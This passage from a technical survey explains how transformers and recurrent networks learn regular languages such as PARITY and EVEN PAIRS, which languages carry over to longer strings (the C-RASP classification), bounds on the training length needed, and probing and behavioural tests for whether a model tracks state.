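To measure how much the lengths have in common for a model, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a separate model for each length and compared the total cost with that of one joint model. Let $N^*_n$ be the smallest sufficient training set for length $n$ alone, and $N^*_{\text{joint}}$ the smallest for all lengths from 2 to $L$ together. The sharing factor is

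$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N^*_n}{N^*_{\text{joint}}}.$$

If a model learns each length in isolation, the joint set needs about as many strings as all the separate sets combined, and $\kappa$ is about 1. If the model learns one rule that works for every length, the joint set can be much smaller, and $\kappa$ is well above 1. If $\kappa$ is below 1, training a separate model for each length would take fewer strings in total.

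The transformer trained on addition modulo 5 with a chain of thought needed 33 sequences for length 5 alone and 30 for length 10 alone. If the other lengths required about as many, the nine models for lengths 2 to 10 would need roughly 9 × 32 = 288 sequences in total. The joint model needed 1,100, so the factor is about 288 / 1,100 = 0.26, close to the exact figure of 0.28.

| Feedback | Transformer | LSTM | Dense-SSM |
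|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 5, final answer only | 0.82 | 21.09 | 35.13 |
| Addition modulo 5, chain of thought | 0.28 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| Addition modulo 5, aligned labels | 1.12 | 4.10 | 9.83 |
| Permutations of five objects, final answer only | 1.34 | 298.38 | 42.97 |
| Permutations of five objects, chain of thought | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Permutations of five objects, aligned labels | 0.78 | 4.55 | 8.76 |

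$\kappa$ isn't proportional to the amount of sharing, so a factor of 298 doesn't mean 30 times as much sharing as a factor of 10. If nine lengths each needed the same number of sequences and one rule worked for all of them, $\kappa$ would be 9. It can be higher only if some lengths need many sequences to learn alone. The LSTM needed 5,900 sequences to learn addition modulo 5 at length 10, but only 707 to learn all lengths from 2 to 10, because short sequences are much easier to learn from when the only feedback is the final answer. This is still sharing, since the short sequences wouldn't help at length 10 if the LSTM had a different rule there.

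With aligned labels, the separate models overlap in the lengths they are trained on. A model that gets a label after each symbol of a 10-symbol string is also trained on the string's first two symbols, its first three, and so on. The transformer's 0.82 for final answers must also come from a narrower range of lengths than 2 to 10, since it never learned that whole range.

Ebrahimi and colleagues repeated the analysis with other transformers, based on Llama 3 and Pythia, and got similar factors. These models use rotary position codes, which encode the distance between two positions. On the permutations, Mamba, a recurrent model whose update rescales each number in the hidden state separately, also learned lengths partly in isolation, though less so than the transformers, so recurrence alone is not quite enough to make a model share a solution across lengths.

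### Sharing and longer inputs

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested their models at twice the maximum training length, and found that they kept working only where sharing factors were high. For addition modulo 5 with training lengths up to 10, the LSTM scored 1.00 at length 20 with aligned labels (sharing factor 4.10), 0.93 with final answers only (21.09) and 0.01 with a chain of thought (1.03). The transformers had low sharing factors with every kind of feedback and failed on longer inputs.

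We would expect this if one rule for all lengths is behind both results, but they don't show that the LSTM always finds such a rule. An LSTM that learned PARITY only from strings of length 5, with final answers, scored 0.09 at length 10. (A coin flip would get half of these strings right, so the scale apparently counts guessing as 0.) When trained with aligned labels instead, it scored 1.00. LSTMs trained on mixed lengths up to 30 with only final answers also scored close to 0 at length 60.

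The sharing factor comes from counting training examples, so it can't show how a transformer works internally. A factor near 1 is consistent with a model that has a separate circuit for each length, or with one that uses much the same method throughout but has to adjust part of it for every length. The two algorithms that Li and colleagues found were not simply lists of cases, and *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports a similar pair for sorting.

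### Gradient descent on EVEN PAIRS

In a small enough transformer, it is possible to follow the training step by step. Huang, Liang and Yang (2025), in *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition*, did this for a model with one attention layer and a linear layer on top. Each combination of symbol and position has its own vector, at right angles to all the others. The linear layer turns each vector into a score, and the output is the average of the scores, weighted by attention:

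$$T(X) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \varphi_\ell \, (u \cdot x_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the vector at position $\ell$, $\varphi_\ell$ is its attention weight, and $u$ holds the weights of the linear layer. A positive output means the model classifies the string as in the language. The model starts with all its weights at zero and trains on all strings up to some maximum length, with every length counting equally.

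On EVEN PAIRS, learning starts with strings of one symbol. These always begin and end with the same symbol, so the right answer is always "in", and the score of position 1 rises. Attention then comes to depend on whether the first and last symbols match. If they match, more weight on position 1 correctly raises the output. For strings whose first and last symbols differ, training moves weight from position 1 to later positions, whose scores become negative. Position 2 occurs in every string of two or more symbols, so its score falls fastest and it receives the most weight.

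By the end of this phase, the model attends mainly to position 1 if the two symbols match and to position 2 if they don't. In 10110100 they differ, so the negative score at position 2 pulls the output towards "out". It doesn't matter which symbol is at position 2.

In the second phase the attention hardly changes. The weights of the linear layer keep growing in proportion to $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and turn towards the direction that separates the two classes of strings by the widest margin. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. The phases are distinct partly because they reduce the learning rate of the attention layer when the second phase begins. Their experiments agree with the theory, but used strings of at most six symbols.

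The set-up also gives a simple example of learning each length separately. The query comes from the last symbol, whose vector is different at every position, so a string of length 5 trains the attention only for strings that end at position 5. The scores are common to all lengths, but the model has to relearn how to compare the first and last symbols at each length. Beyond the maximum training length, it hasn't learned this comparison, and its attention falls back to equal weights. This results from how the model encodes positions, and a different encoding could allow more sharing between lengths.

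### PARITY as a chain of comparisons

The same model can't compute PARITY in one pass, but Huang and colleagues show that a model trained only on EVEN PAIRS can do it in several. It compares the first and last symbols, adds a 0 to the end if they match and a 1 if they don't, and deletes the first symbol. After $L - 1$ rounds, the last symbol it added is the parity of the original string. For 10110100:

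| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Last symbol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Symbol it adds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The result is 0, so the number of 1s is even. The last symbol now serves as the automaton's state, and the model updates it once per round. Because the model deletes a symbol each time it adds one, the string always has eight symbols, and the model never processes a string of a new length.

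Huang and colleagues also trained a model on the chain of thought without deleting anything. In their experiments, the gradient vanished when they used the chain alone, but training worked when they started from a model that had learned EVEN PAIRS or mixed in shorter strings with EVEN PAIRS labels. They then proved that training goes through two phases much like those above.

The proof for the chain covers one original length $L_0$ at a time. When the string has grown to length $L$, the model has to compare the last symbol with the one at position $L - L_0 + 1$. For a string that now has six symbols, that is position 3 if the string started with four symbols and position 2 if it started with five. The model's query depends only on the last symbol and its position, which are the same in both cases, so the two original lengths place conflicting requirements on the same weights.

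This may be part of the reason for the factor of 0.28. The transformers in the sharing experiments had six layers, and an equals sign marked the end of the input, so they could work out how far back to look. But they had to learn to do this, whereas a model trained on one length can always look back the same distance. If so, mixed lengths are harder because of the work of finding the right symbol rather than adding it. The low factors with the other two kinds of feedback need a different explanation, since with those the model never has to find its place again after the end of the input.

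### From a tree of histories to an automaton

Recurrent networks can start by memorising too. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on PARITY, using all strings of up to 10 symbols. At regular points in training, they recorded the hidden vector after each string and treated nearly identical vectors as the same state. Each new symbol leads from one state to another, so they could draw the states and transitions as an automaton.

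At first the automaton had few states and gave arbitrary answers, because the initial weights were small and left the vectors close together. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each of the 2,047 binary strings of up to 10 symbols, including the empty one, so the network was in effect a lookup table. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. The error on longer strings then suddenly dropped at all lengths at once, and the network still gave correct answers on strings of 10,000 symbols.

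Nothing in the training data rewards merging, since the tree already gives the right answers. Van Rossem and Saxe explain it by the fact that similar hidden vectors produce similar outputs. Suppose that 10110 and 1 have nearby vectors and that the network already gives the right answer after 1. Both histories need the same answers from here on, so moving the vector for 10110 towards the one for 1 also makes its output more accurate. In their simplified model of two nearby vectors, the squared distance between them after training is

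$$d^2 = \frac{A}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{A^2}{4} + B^2}.$$

$B$ measures how much the right answers differ over all continuations in the training data. If they differ at all, $d$ stays above zero and the two histories remain apart. If they never differ, $B = 0$ and the distance shrinks to zero whenever $A$ is negative. Roughly, that requires

$$C < N\,G^{\,n-m},$$

where $N$ is the number of continuations in the data, $m$ the length of the shorter history, $n$ the length of the shortest continuation, and $C$ an unknown constant. $G$ is the factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, and it is less than 1. Mergers are therefore more likely with more data and longer histories, and usually with smaller initial weights.

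The experiments fit this well. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged had the same correct answers for every continuation, which is the condition for two histories to share a state. Many pairs of short histories that could have merged did not, so the final automaton had more than the two states PARITY needs. A standard algorithm for removing redundant states reduced it to two.

### Why merging works at any length

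Suppose that every string of 10 symbols leaves a recurrent network with the same hidden vector as some shorter string that needs the same answers. An eleventh symbol then has the same effect after either string, so the network treats any 11-symbol string exactly like a string of at most 10 symbols, for which it already gives the right answers. The same argument extends to 12 symbols and beyond, so longer strings never produce a hidden vector that short strings haven't already produced, and the network gives the right answers for them too.

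In practice the vectors are only nearly identical, so the argument also requires that the small differences don't grow as the network keeps applying its update. The test at length 10,000 suggests they didn't grow here.

Merging depends on the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both in recurrent networks, and every network fitted its training set. But accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped abruptly from 50% to 100% as the data increased and the initial weights got smaller. With too little data or initial weights that were too large, a network memorised the training strings and could only guess at longer ones. Van Rossem and Saxe saw similar mergers on randomly generated automata with up to seven states.

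Marchetti and colleagues found further evidence, which they consider only partial, that training can lead recurrent networks to a step-by-step solution. When they trained these networks on a group made of two counters, the weights that carry the hidden state forward developed a block structure like the one in their hand-built network of constant width.

### Looking for mergers in a transformer

Van Rossem and Saxe looked for the same process in a one-layer transformer learning subtraction modulo 96. They found no clear mergers in its hidden vectors, but its attention patterns first became more varied and then merged, much like the states of the recurrent network. The value vectors showed a weaker form of this pattern. Addition gave similar results.

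It is hard to say what this means for regular languages. Each problem had only two numbers, so the experiment couldn't test longer inputs. The number of states found also depended on how close two vectors had to be to count as the same state. With a threshold much larger or smaller than the one used, the method found either a single state or the maximum number throughout training.

Even if a transformer merged the vectors at the ends of two histories, it wouldn't get the same benefit as a recurrent network. Suppose the last symbols of 10110 and 1 had identical vectors in every layer. When the next symbol arrives, attention reads all the earlier positions, five in one case and one in the other. The outputs can therefore still differ, and the step from 10 symbols to 11 no longer follows. For the argument to work, the transformer would also have to learn to ignore everything before the last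 position, and training on short strings doesn't particularly encourage that.

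## Which regular languages transformers carry over to longer strings

Trained transformers stay accurate on some regular languages even when strings are many times longer than any they have seen, and researchers can now predict fairly reliably which languages these are.

Delétang and colleagues compared architectures on this in 2022. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using a constant supply of new strings with 1 to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. For each task they reported the best of 10 seeds, and for transformers also the best of five ways to encode position, one of which was to leave positions out. These are the average accuracies on the four regular tasks:

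| Task | Chance | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN PAIRS | 50% | 96.4% | 100% |
| PARITY | 50% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Position of a walker on a ring | 20% | 61.9% | 100% |
| Modular arithmetic without brackets | 20% | 24.2% | 100% |

Delétang and colleagues suspected that transformers fail on longer strings because the position codes take on new values there. In a transformer trained to reverse strings, the first layer's activations looked similar at lengths 40 and 50 but completely different at length 150. Position codes can't fully explain the failure on PARITY, because one of the five variants had none and the order of the symbols doesn't matter in PARITY. The transformer solved EVEN PAIRS but was close to guessing on PARITY, even though both languages are regular, so predicting the difference takes a finer classification than "regular".

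### Programs that count

The most successful classification so far uses C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. Each line of a C-RASP program computes a value at every position of a string. A line can check which symbol is at that position, count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract counts, compare the results, or combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The program's answer is the value of its last line at the end of the string.

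Take the language (ab)\*, which contains the strings that repeat ab any number of times. Three lines are enough:

1. *height* = the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far
2. *error* = height is below 0 or above 1
3. *accept* = height is 0 and there have been no errors so far

Here is the program on ababba:

| Symbol | a | b | a | b | b | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
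| Errors so far | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The height ends at 0, as it should, but the error at position 5 remains in the count, so the program rejects the string.

Attention is well suited to this kind of program. When it weights all positions equally, it computes the fraction of a's and the fraction of b's. Both fractions have the same denominator, so the larger count gives the larger fraction at any length. Unlike on PARITY, the network doesn't have to recover the actual number of a's.

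C-RASP can count without limit but cannot take remainders. It can express MAJORITY, which no finite automaton can recognise because one symbol's lead over the other can grow without limit. C-RASP is therefore not just a weaker kind of automaton.

### Why a counting program should carry over

Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in a related language. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved part of this conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They imagine an ideal learner that, for each maximum length $n$, picks a transformer that is about as simple as possible among those that give the right answers on all strings of up to $n/2$ symbols. Simplicity here means few layers and heads, low numerical precision, small weights, and little attention that depends only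 on the distance between positions.

If a C-RASP program for the task exists, then once $n$ is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to $n$ symbols, even though its training covered only the shorter half of that range. The program corresponds to a transformer of limited complexity that is correct at every length, so the learner never needs to choose a more complex one. Only finitely many different algorithms fall within that complexity limit. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training strings are long enough to include a mistake by each, only correct algorithms remain.

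Real training is much less idealised than the theorem assumes. Gradient descent uses a sample of the strings, may not fit them perfectly, and doesn't search for the simplest solution. The theorem also doesn't prove that transformers must fail on a task without a program.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on 17 regular languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested generalisation on strings of 101 to 150, counting a string as correct only if the output was right at every step. They started each string at a random position number so that training also covered the position vectors needed for long strings. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on the 13 languages with programs and failed on those without.

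These programs could check whether a position number is, for example, even, and they could look a fixed number of places back. The first ability is enough to recognise even-length strings of a's, which plain C-RASP can't do. Neither helps with PARITY, or with a language over a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e must be b. A recurrent network can easily recognise that last language, since it only has to overwrite one bit at each a or b and ignore every e.

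### Two languages that differ in one block

Writing a C-RASP program for a language shows that the language is in C-RASP, but failing to find a program doesn't show that none exists. In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang and colleagues gave the first method for deciding whether any given regular language is in C-RASP. They illustrate the problem with (ab+bbaa)\*, whose strings consist of the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and (ab+aabb)\*, whose blocks are ab and aabb. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to longer strings in the first language but not in the second.

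The height from the earlier program is again useful here, but in both languages it leaves one ambiguity. In (ab+bbaa)\*, the height is −1 after b and also after bba, yet only a b may follow in the first case and only an a in the second. A second count can separate them. Let the *balance* be the number of positions so far with height −1, minus twice the number with height −2:

| Symbol | b | b | a | a | a | b |
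|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Balance | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balance is 1 after b and 0 after bba, no matter how many blocks came before. A program can accept a string if the height ends at 0 and three conditions hold at every position: the height is between −2 and 1, the balance is at least −1, and the balance is 0 whenever the height is 0.

In (ab+aabb)\*, the height is 1 after both a and aab, but either symbol may follow a, while only b may follow aab. Another count can't tell these prefixes apart if its change at each step depends only on the symbol read and the current height. To stay within fixed limits on strings of any length, the count must return to its starting value after each complete block. In ab, the change on reading a at height 0 must therefore cancel the change on reading b at height 1. The outer two symbols of aabb produce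 the same two changes, so the changes from the inner a and b must also cancel. The count therefore has the same value after aab as after a.

### A test for any regular language

The general method works with a string's effect, which is the state the string leads to from each of the automaton's states, as in the rows of the table where we combined the segments of 10110100. The effects of all possible strings form the language's syntactic monoid, which has 2 elements for PARITY, 5 for EVEN PAIRS and 120 for SYM(5).

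The method searches for counts that stay bounded, as we did above, and adds them one at a time. Each new count must contain information that the previous ones lack, so the search ends. If the counts together separate all the effects, the language is in C-RASP. Yang and colleagues prove that otherwise no program exists, because a count that grows without limit can't separate the remaining cases on long strings either. The running time is polynomial in the number of effects, which can be much larger than the number of states. An automaton with five states can have up to $5^5 = 3{,}125$ effects.

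There is also a simpler test, which every regular language in C-RASP passes. It uses three terms from algebra:

- A language contains a *group* if repeating some string makes its effect go round in a cycle instead of settling down.
- A string's effect is *idempotent* if reading the string twice has the same effect as reading it once.
- Two effects are in the same *R-class* if we can get from either one to the other by adding symbols at the end.

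To pass, a language must contain no groups and have at most one idempotent in each R-class. The second condition rules out memory that can be overwritten. If $e$ and $f$ are two idempotents in one R-class, then $ef$ has the same effect as $f$, and $fe$ has the same effect as $e$, so the automaton has to track which came last. The number of times each has occurred isn't enough to determine this.

In (ab+aabb)\*, the strings ba and baab are such a pair. From either the state after a or the state after aab, ba leads to the state after a and baab leads to the state after aab, so the language fails the test. In (ab+bbaa)\*, no symbol takes two states to the same state, except the state for strings that no continuation can bring into the language, so no string can overwrite the effect of an earlier one.

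A language can pass the simple test without having a C-RASP program, but the two tests rarely give different results in practice. Yang and colleagues found few such languages for their experiments.

### Results on 125 languages

Yang and colleagues tested the classification on 125 regular languages, most of which they generated at random. For each language, they trained GPT-2-style transformers to output the automaton's state after every symbol. They used 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols and held out a fifth of them. They then tested the transformers on ten length ranges, the longest being 451 to 500 symbols, with 1,000 strings in each range beyond the training lengths.

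Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond length 50 on languages in C-RASP, but fell rapidly on the others, usually soon after the training range ended. The same split appeared with ten times as much data, and on 50 more complex languages with training strings of up to 200 symbols. More data of the same length therefore does not fix the failure outside C-RASP, at least at this scale.

The selection of models makes the failures more convincing than the successes. For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate that did best on the longest test strings, among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts to find five runs with perfect accuracy on held-out strings of the training lengths. Even with these advantages, transformers failed on languages outside C-RASP. The successes show that training can find good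 solutions, but not how often an ordinary run would find one. Averaging over the five runs instead of plotting the best one gave the same split between languages inside and outside C-RASP.

The transformers had no position codes, and they output each state at a separator placed after the symbol. Both features matter when comparing these results with other experiments. The separator meant that the model could reach the latest symbol only through attention, because the residual connection would otherwise have carried the symbol directly to the output. Yang and colleagues argue that a model that really tracks the state should handle added symbols that have no effect.

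### PARITY, EVEN PAIRS and SYM(5)

All three languages from the games fail the simple test:

| Language | Groups | Idempotents that share an R-class |
|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 1, 11, 111 and so on alternate between two effects | none |
| SYM(5) | repeating 0 goes through a cycle of five effects | none |
| EVEN PAIRS | none | 1 and 10, and also 0 and 01 |

For EVEN PAIRS, the effect of a nonempty string depends only on its first and last symbols, so 110 has the same effect as 10, and 101 has the same effect as 1. Repeating a string changes neither symbol, so all four combinations are idempotent. Appending symbols to a string can change its last symbol but not its first, so the strings that begin with 1 form one R-class with two idempotents.

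The theory thus predicts failure on longer strings for all three, and the GPT in the 2024 games did fail on all three somewhere beyond length 25. For PARITY and SYM(5) this agreement means something, because the extra position information in the work of Huang and colleagues doesn't help with either language. (For SYM(5), that depends on the usual conjecture about circuits.)

The agreement is weaker evidence for EVEN PAIRS, because the GPT had position vectors, which the theory leaves out, and the transformers of Delétang and colleagues reached 96.4% on the same language. A program that can look one place back from the end symbol # can read the last binary symbol. It can also find the first symbol, where the number of positions so far is 1, and compare the two. The theorem of Huang and colleagues therefore predicts success if training covers all the position vectors. Training in the games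 probably didn't cover them all, so untrained positions explain the GPT's eventual failure on EVEN PAIRS better than the lack of a counting program does.

This advantage would be lost if the strings could also contain a symbol, e, that does nothing. The last 0 or 1 might then be any distance from the end, so looking back a fixed number of places would no longer be enough to find it. EVEN PAIRS would then include the task of finding the latest symbol other than e, and no program exists for that task even with this position information.

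### How long the training strings have to be

The guarantee for C-RASP begins at some length, and no general formula can calculate that length from the size of a program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, even for programs that count positions defined by other counts, as the one for (ab)\* does.

Their proof starts from equations in whole numbers, such as $x \cdot y = z$. For any system of such equations, they write a program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts form a solution. If there is no solution, the program rejects every string, as does a program that always answers "out". With a formula for the required length, we could compare the two programs on all strings up to that length and learn whether a solution exists. Yuri Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this for all equations, so the formula can't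 exist. This result concerns the worst case over all programs, and many individual languages may need only short strings.

The training length needed does have a bound for transformers that round their numbers to a fixed precision both inside and outside attention. These models can count only up to a threshold, and the training strings they need are at most exponentially long in the size of the program. Some languages require strings that long. For example, the number in the condition "more than 1,000,000 1s" takes only 20 binary digits to write, but the condition differs from "more than 1,000,001 1s" only on strings with exactly 1,000,001 1s.

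Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the strings needed to separate such programs can be very repetitive. A long repetitive string can have a short description, such as "a million 1s in a row". By counting descriptions instead of strings, they reduced the number of training examples that suffice from doubly exponential in the program's size to exponential.

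If we cap the number of 1s at 50, PARITY stays the same on strings of at most 50 symbols, but it is now in C-RASP, because a program can list the permitted counts: 0, 2, 4 and so on. Yet in experiments transformers fail to generalise on capped PARITY too. Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the size of the program may explain this apparent contradiction. A list of permitted counts grows in proportion to the cap $k$, so the upper bound on the number of examples needed is exponential in $k$. For the language "more than $k$ 1s", the program grows only with $\log k$ and the bound is polynomial, and they found almost perfect generalisation. Upper bounds don't prove that capped PARITY needs so many examples, but these do suggest that the length of the shortest program matters as well as whether one exists.

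None of these bounds covers (ab)\*, which requires comparing growing counts at every position. The same is true of (ab+bbaa)\*, although transformers learn it from strings of at most 50 symbols.

### A few long strings or many short ones

A fixed amount of training text can contain many short strings or fewer long ones. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) worked out how the number of strings trades off against their length for transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings.

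One task is to detect whether every symbol of an alphabet has appeared. With 15 symbols, a string of length 14 or less cannot contain them all. At length 15, only about three random strings in a million do, but at length 75 about 92% do. Millions of short strings may therefore include hardly any that contain every symbol.

The same thing happens with any automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let $C$ be a bound on the number of such moves needed to expose every difference between the learned model and the right one, and let $s$ be the number of symbols. Until the automaton reaches a state it can't leave, each random symbol moves it on with a probability of at least $1/s$. With $N$ random training strings of up to $K$ symbols, the error on strings of that length or longer is, with high probability, at most

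$$\frac{s}{s-1} \cdot \frac{B}{N\,a(K)}, \qquad a(K) = P\big(\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials}\big),$$

where each trial succeeds with probability $1/s$, and $B$ depends on the sizes of the two networks and on how certain we want to be. For a binary alphabet and $C = 10$, the bound gives:

| Length $K$ | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a(K)$ | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
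| Strings needed, relative to $a(K) = 1$ | 1,024 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Total symbols needed, on the same scale | 10,240 | 99 | 34 | 28 | 31 |

Increasing string length from 10 to 15 cuts the total amount of text by a factor of about 100. Beyond length 25, longer strings use up the budget for little further gain.

Henry and colleagues assume an idealised learner that draws random weights until they fit the training set, and their constants are too large to give realistic numbers for an actual model. They also trained transformers in the usual way on three families of tasks, kept the runs that fitted the training data perfectly, and tested those at five times the training length. Longer training strings again reduced the number needed, often by a lot.

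This advice is of little use for PARITY, whose automaton keeps returning to both of its states. The string 0101 uses all four of the automaton's transitions, so a transformer trained on every string of four symbols has been trained on every transition.

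## How to tell whether a model holds the state

A transformer that judges every PARITY string of 25 symbols correctly could be tracking the parity, counting all the 1s once the string ends, or combining segments in a tree. Its answers alone don't show which, so researchers have examined and altered models' internal vectors and compared models' behaviour after chosen input sequences.

### Plots and cluster scores

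The simplest method is to label each internal vector with the true state and check whether the vectors for different states form separate clusters. The t-SNE plots and silhouette scores from the 2024 games work this way, but they can miss a state that takes up only a small part of each vector.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer with GPT-2's architecture that had learned to predict the next turn on random drives through Manhattan. They found that its vectors group by which turns are legal. They sorted 4,516 intersections into 104 groups with the same legal turns, and for 91% of the intersections, the vector was closest in direction to its own group's average. The vectors also distinguish individual intersections. Matching each vector to the nearest intersection average gives the taxi's true position 99.7% of the time, even though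 many positions would probably share each cluster on a plot coloured by intersection.

Clusters can also appear without any state tracking. In a valid string of (ab)\*, the last symbol determines the state, so a network that only passes on the current symbol would get a perfect silhouette score.

### Linear probes

A linear probe, like those of Li and colleagues, learns which directions in the vectors predict the state, so unrelated variation affects it less than it affects a silhouette score.

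How much we can learn from a successful probe depends on the language. On PARITY, a linear classifier that receives the 25 raw symbols can classify at most 58% of strings correctly, so a probe that does much better must be using something the network has computed. On EVEN PAIRS, the state consists of the first and latest symbols, so a probe could read it from a vector that only contains copies of both. Baselines make a probe's success easier to interpret, and *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) compares its probes with two, an untrained network and the last eight symbols.

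Sometimes a probe only recovers what the model's output also shows. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested six language models on tracking a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe still recovered the right one far more often than chance. But that value was often the model's second choice, and the probe never did better than the model's output scores.

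### Changing the internal activity

Li and colleagues also copied vectors from one run of a model into another, a method called activation patching. On PARITY, we could use the strings 10110100 and 00110100, which differ only in their first symbol. If copying the vector at position 5 from one run into the other reverses the answer, then information about the first symbol reached position 5 and the model used it.

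A probe can decode information that a model barely uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets of many types. To close a bracket correctly, a model must identify the most recently opened one that is still open. A probe could estimate nesting depth, but removing the direction the probe used did not reduce accuracy on the harder tasks. Blocking attention to the one matching bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points on distant pairs, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that removing features only the probe relied on changed the model's output much less than removing features that both the probe and the model relied on.

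Removing a direction that the model uses may also have no effect, because the model has a second copy of the information or can recompute it from earlier symbols. Using other interventions, Sharma and colleagues found that directions that had appeared unused help attention locate the matching bracket.

Even if editing a model's activations clearly changes its next answer, the model may not carry the state forward. If we replace an LSTM's hidden state after five symbols, every later answer follows from the replacement. In a transformer, later positions can still attend to the earlier symbols and bypass the edit.

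### Accuracy on longer strings

Testing a model on strings longer than those it was trained on shows whether its rule carries over, but not whether the rule involves a running state. Failure is evidence against state tracking, although untrained position vectors can also cause it. Success doesn't establish state tracking either, because counting and retrieval can both work far beyond the training length. The bracket models, for example, were at least 99.4% accurate on longer strings and on more deeply nested ones, and they did it by fetching the matching bracket.

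### Comparing two histories

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned Myhill and Nerode's definition of a state into a test of behaviour. It needs only the probabilities that a model gives to the next symbol. The model accepts a continuation if every symbol in it gets a probability above a threshold, which was 0.01 in the main experiments. The test has two parts:

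- *Compression*: after two histories in the same state, the model should accept the same continuations.
- *Distinction*: after two histories in different states, it should accept different continuations, and the differences should be the right ones.

Their automata accept every string that contains no illegal move. For PARITY, we therefore have to add the end symbol and the verdict as further symbols, so that 11#in and 1#out are valid and 11#out is not:

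| Continuation | After 11 (Even) | After 0 (Even) | After 1 (Odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| #in | valid | valid | invalid |
| #out | invalid | invalid | valid |
| 1#in | invalid | invalid | valid |
| 1#out | valid | valid | invalid |

We test compression with the histories 11 and 0. We sample continuations from the model after 11 and check whether it also accepts them after 0. If it rejects any of them, the pair fails.

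The histories 1 and 0 test whether the model distinguishes different states. Any binary string followed by # is valid after both, so only the verdict, in or out, can separate them. Each binary string gives one shortest continuation that is valid after 1 but not after 0, such as #out, 0#out or 1#in. Distinction recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after 1 and rejects after 0. Distinction precision is the share of the continuations the model accepts after 1 and rejects after 0 that are actually valid after 1 but not after 0.

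Suppose a model has memorised the verdict for every string of up to three binary symbols and gives "in" and "out" equal probability on longer ones. After 11 it accepts 00#out, because 1100 has four symbols and the model gives both verdicts equal probability. After 0 it correctly rejects the same continuation, because it has memorised the verdict for 000, so the pair 11 and 0 fails. For the pair 1 and 0, the model gets 7 of the 15 continuations with up to three binary symbols right, which gives a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 1.

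Ordinary next-symbol accuracy would hardly reveal whether a model tracks the state. In a string of 25 binary symbols followed by # and a verdict, 26 of the 27 symbols are valid whatever the parity. A model that doesn't track parity and guesses the verdict at random would still be right 98% of the time.

A model can easily pass a compression test without holding the state. If we use 11 and 00 instead of 11 and 0, the memorising model passes because it starts guessing at the same point after both histories. A model that always guesses passes every compression test but has zero distinction recall, so we need both measures.

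A transformer that counts the 1s correctly at the end of the string would pass both the compression and distinction tests without tracking the parity along the way. The tests therefore measure whether a model's behaviour is consistent with the state, however the model produces that behaviour.

### Taxi routes and Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route lists the origin, the destination and then the turns, and the state is the current intersection and the destination. They also tested two existing models of the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board.

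| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with varied travel costs | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three taxi models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and linear probes found the current intersection in at least 91% of cases. The low scores did, however, predict failures after detours. When random legal turns replaced a tenth of its choices, the model trained on shortest routes completed only 8% of its journeys validly, down from 99% without them. In Othello, the same proportion of random moves reduced valid games to 5% for the championship model, but only to 97% for the synthetic one. The two Othello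 models also show that compression can range from almost none to almost perfect depending on the training data.

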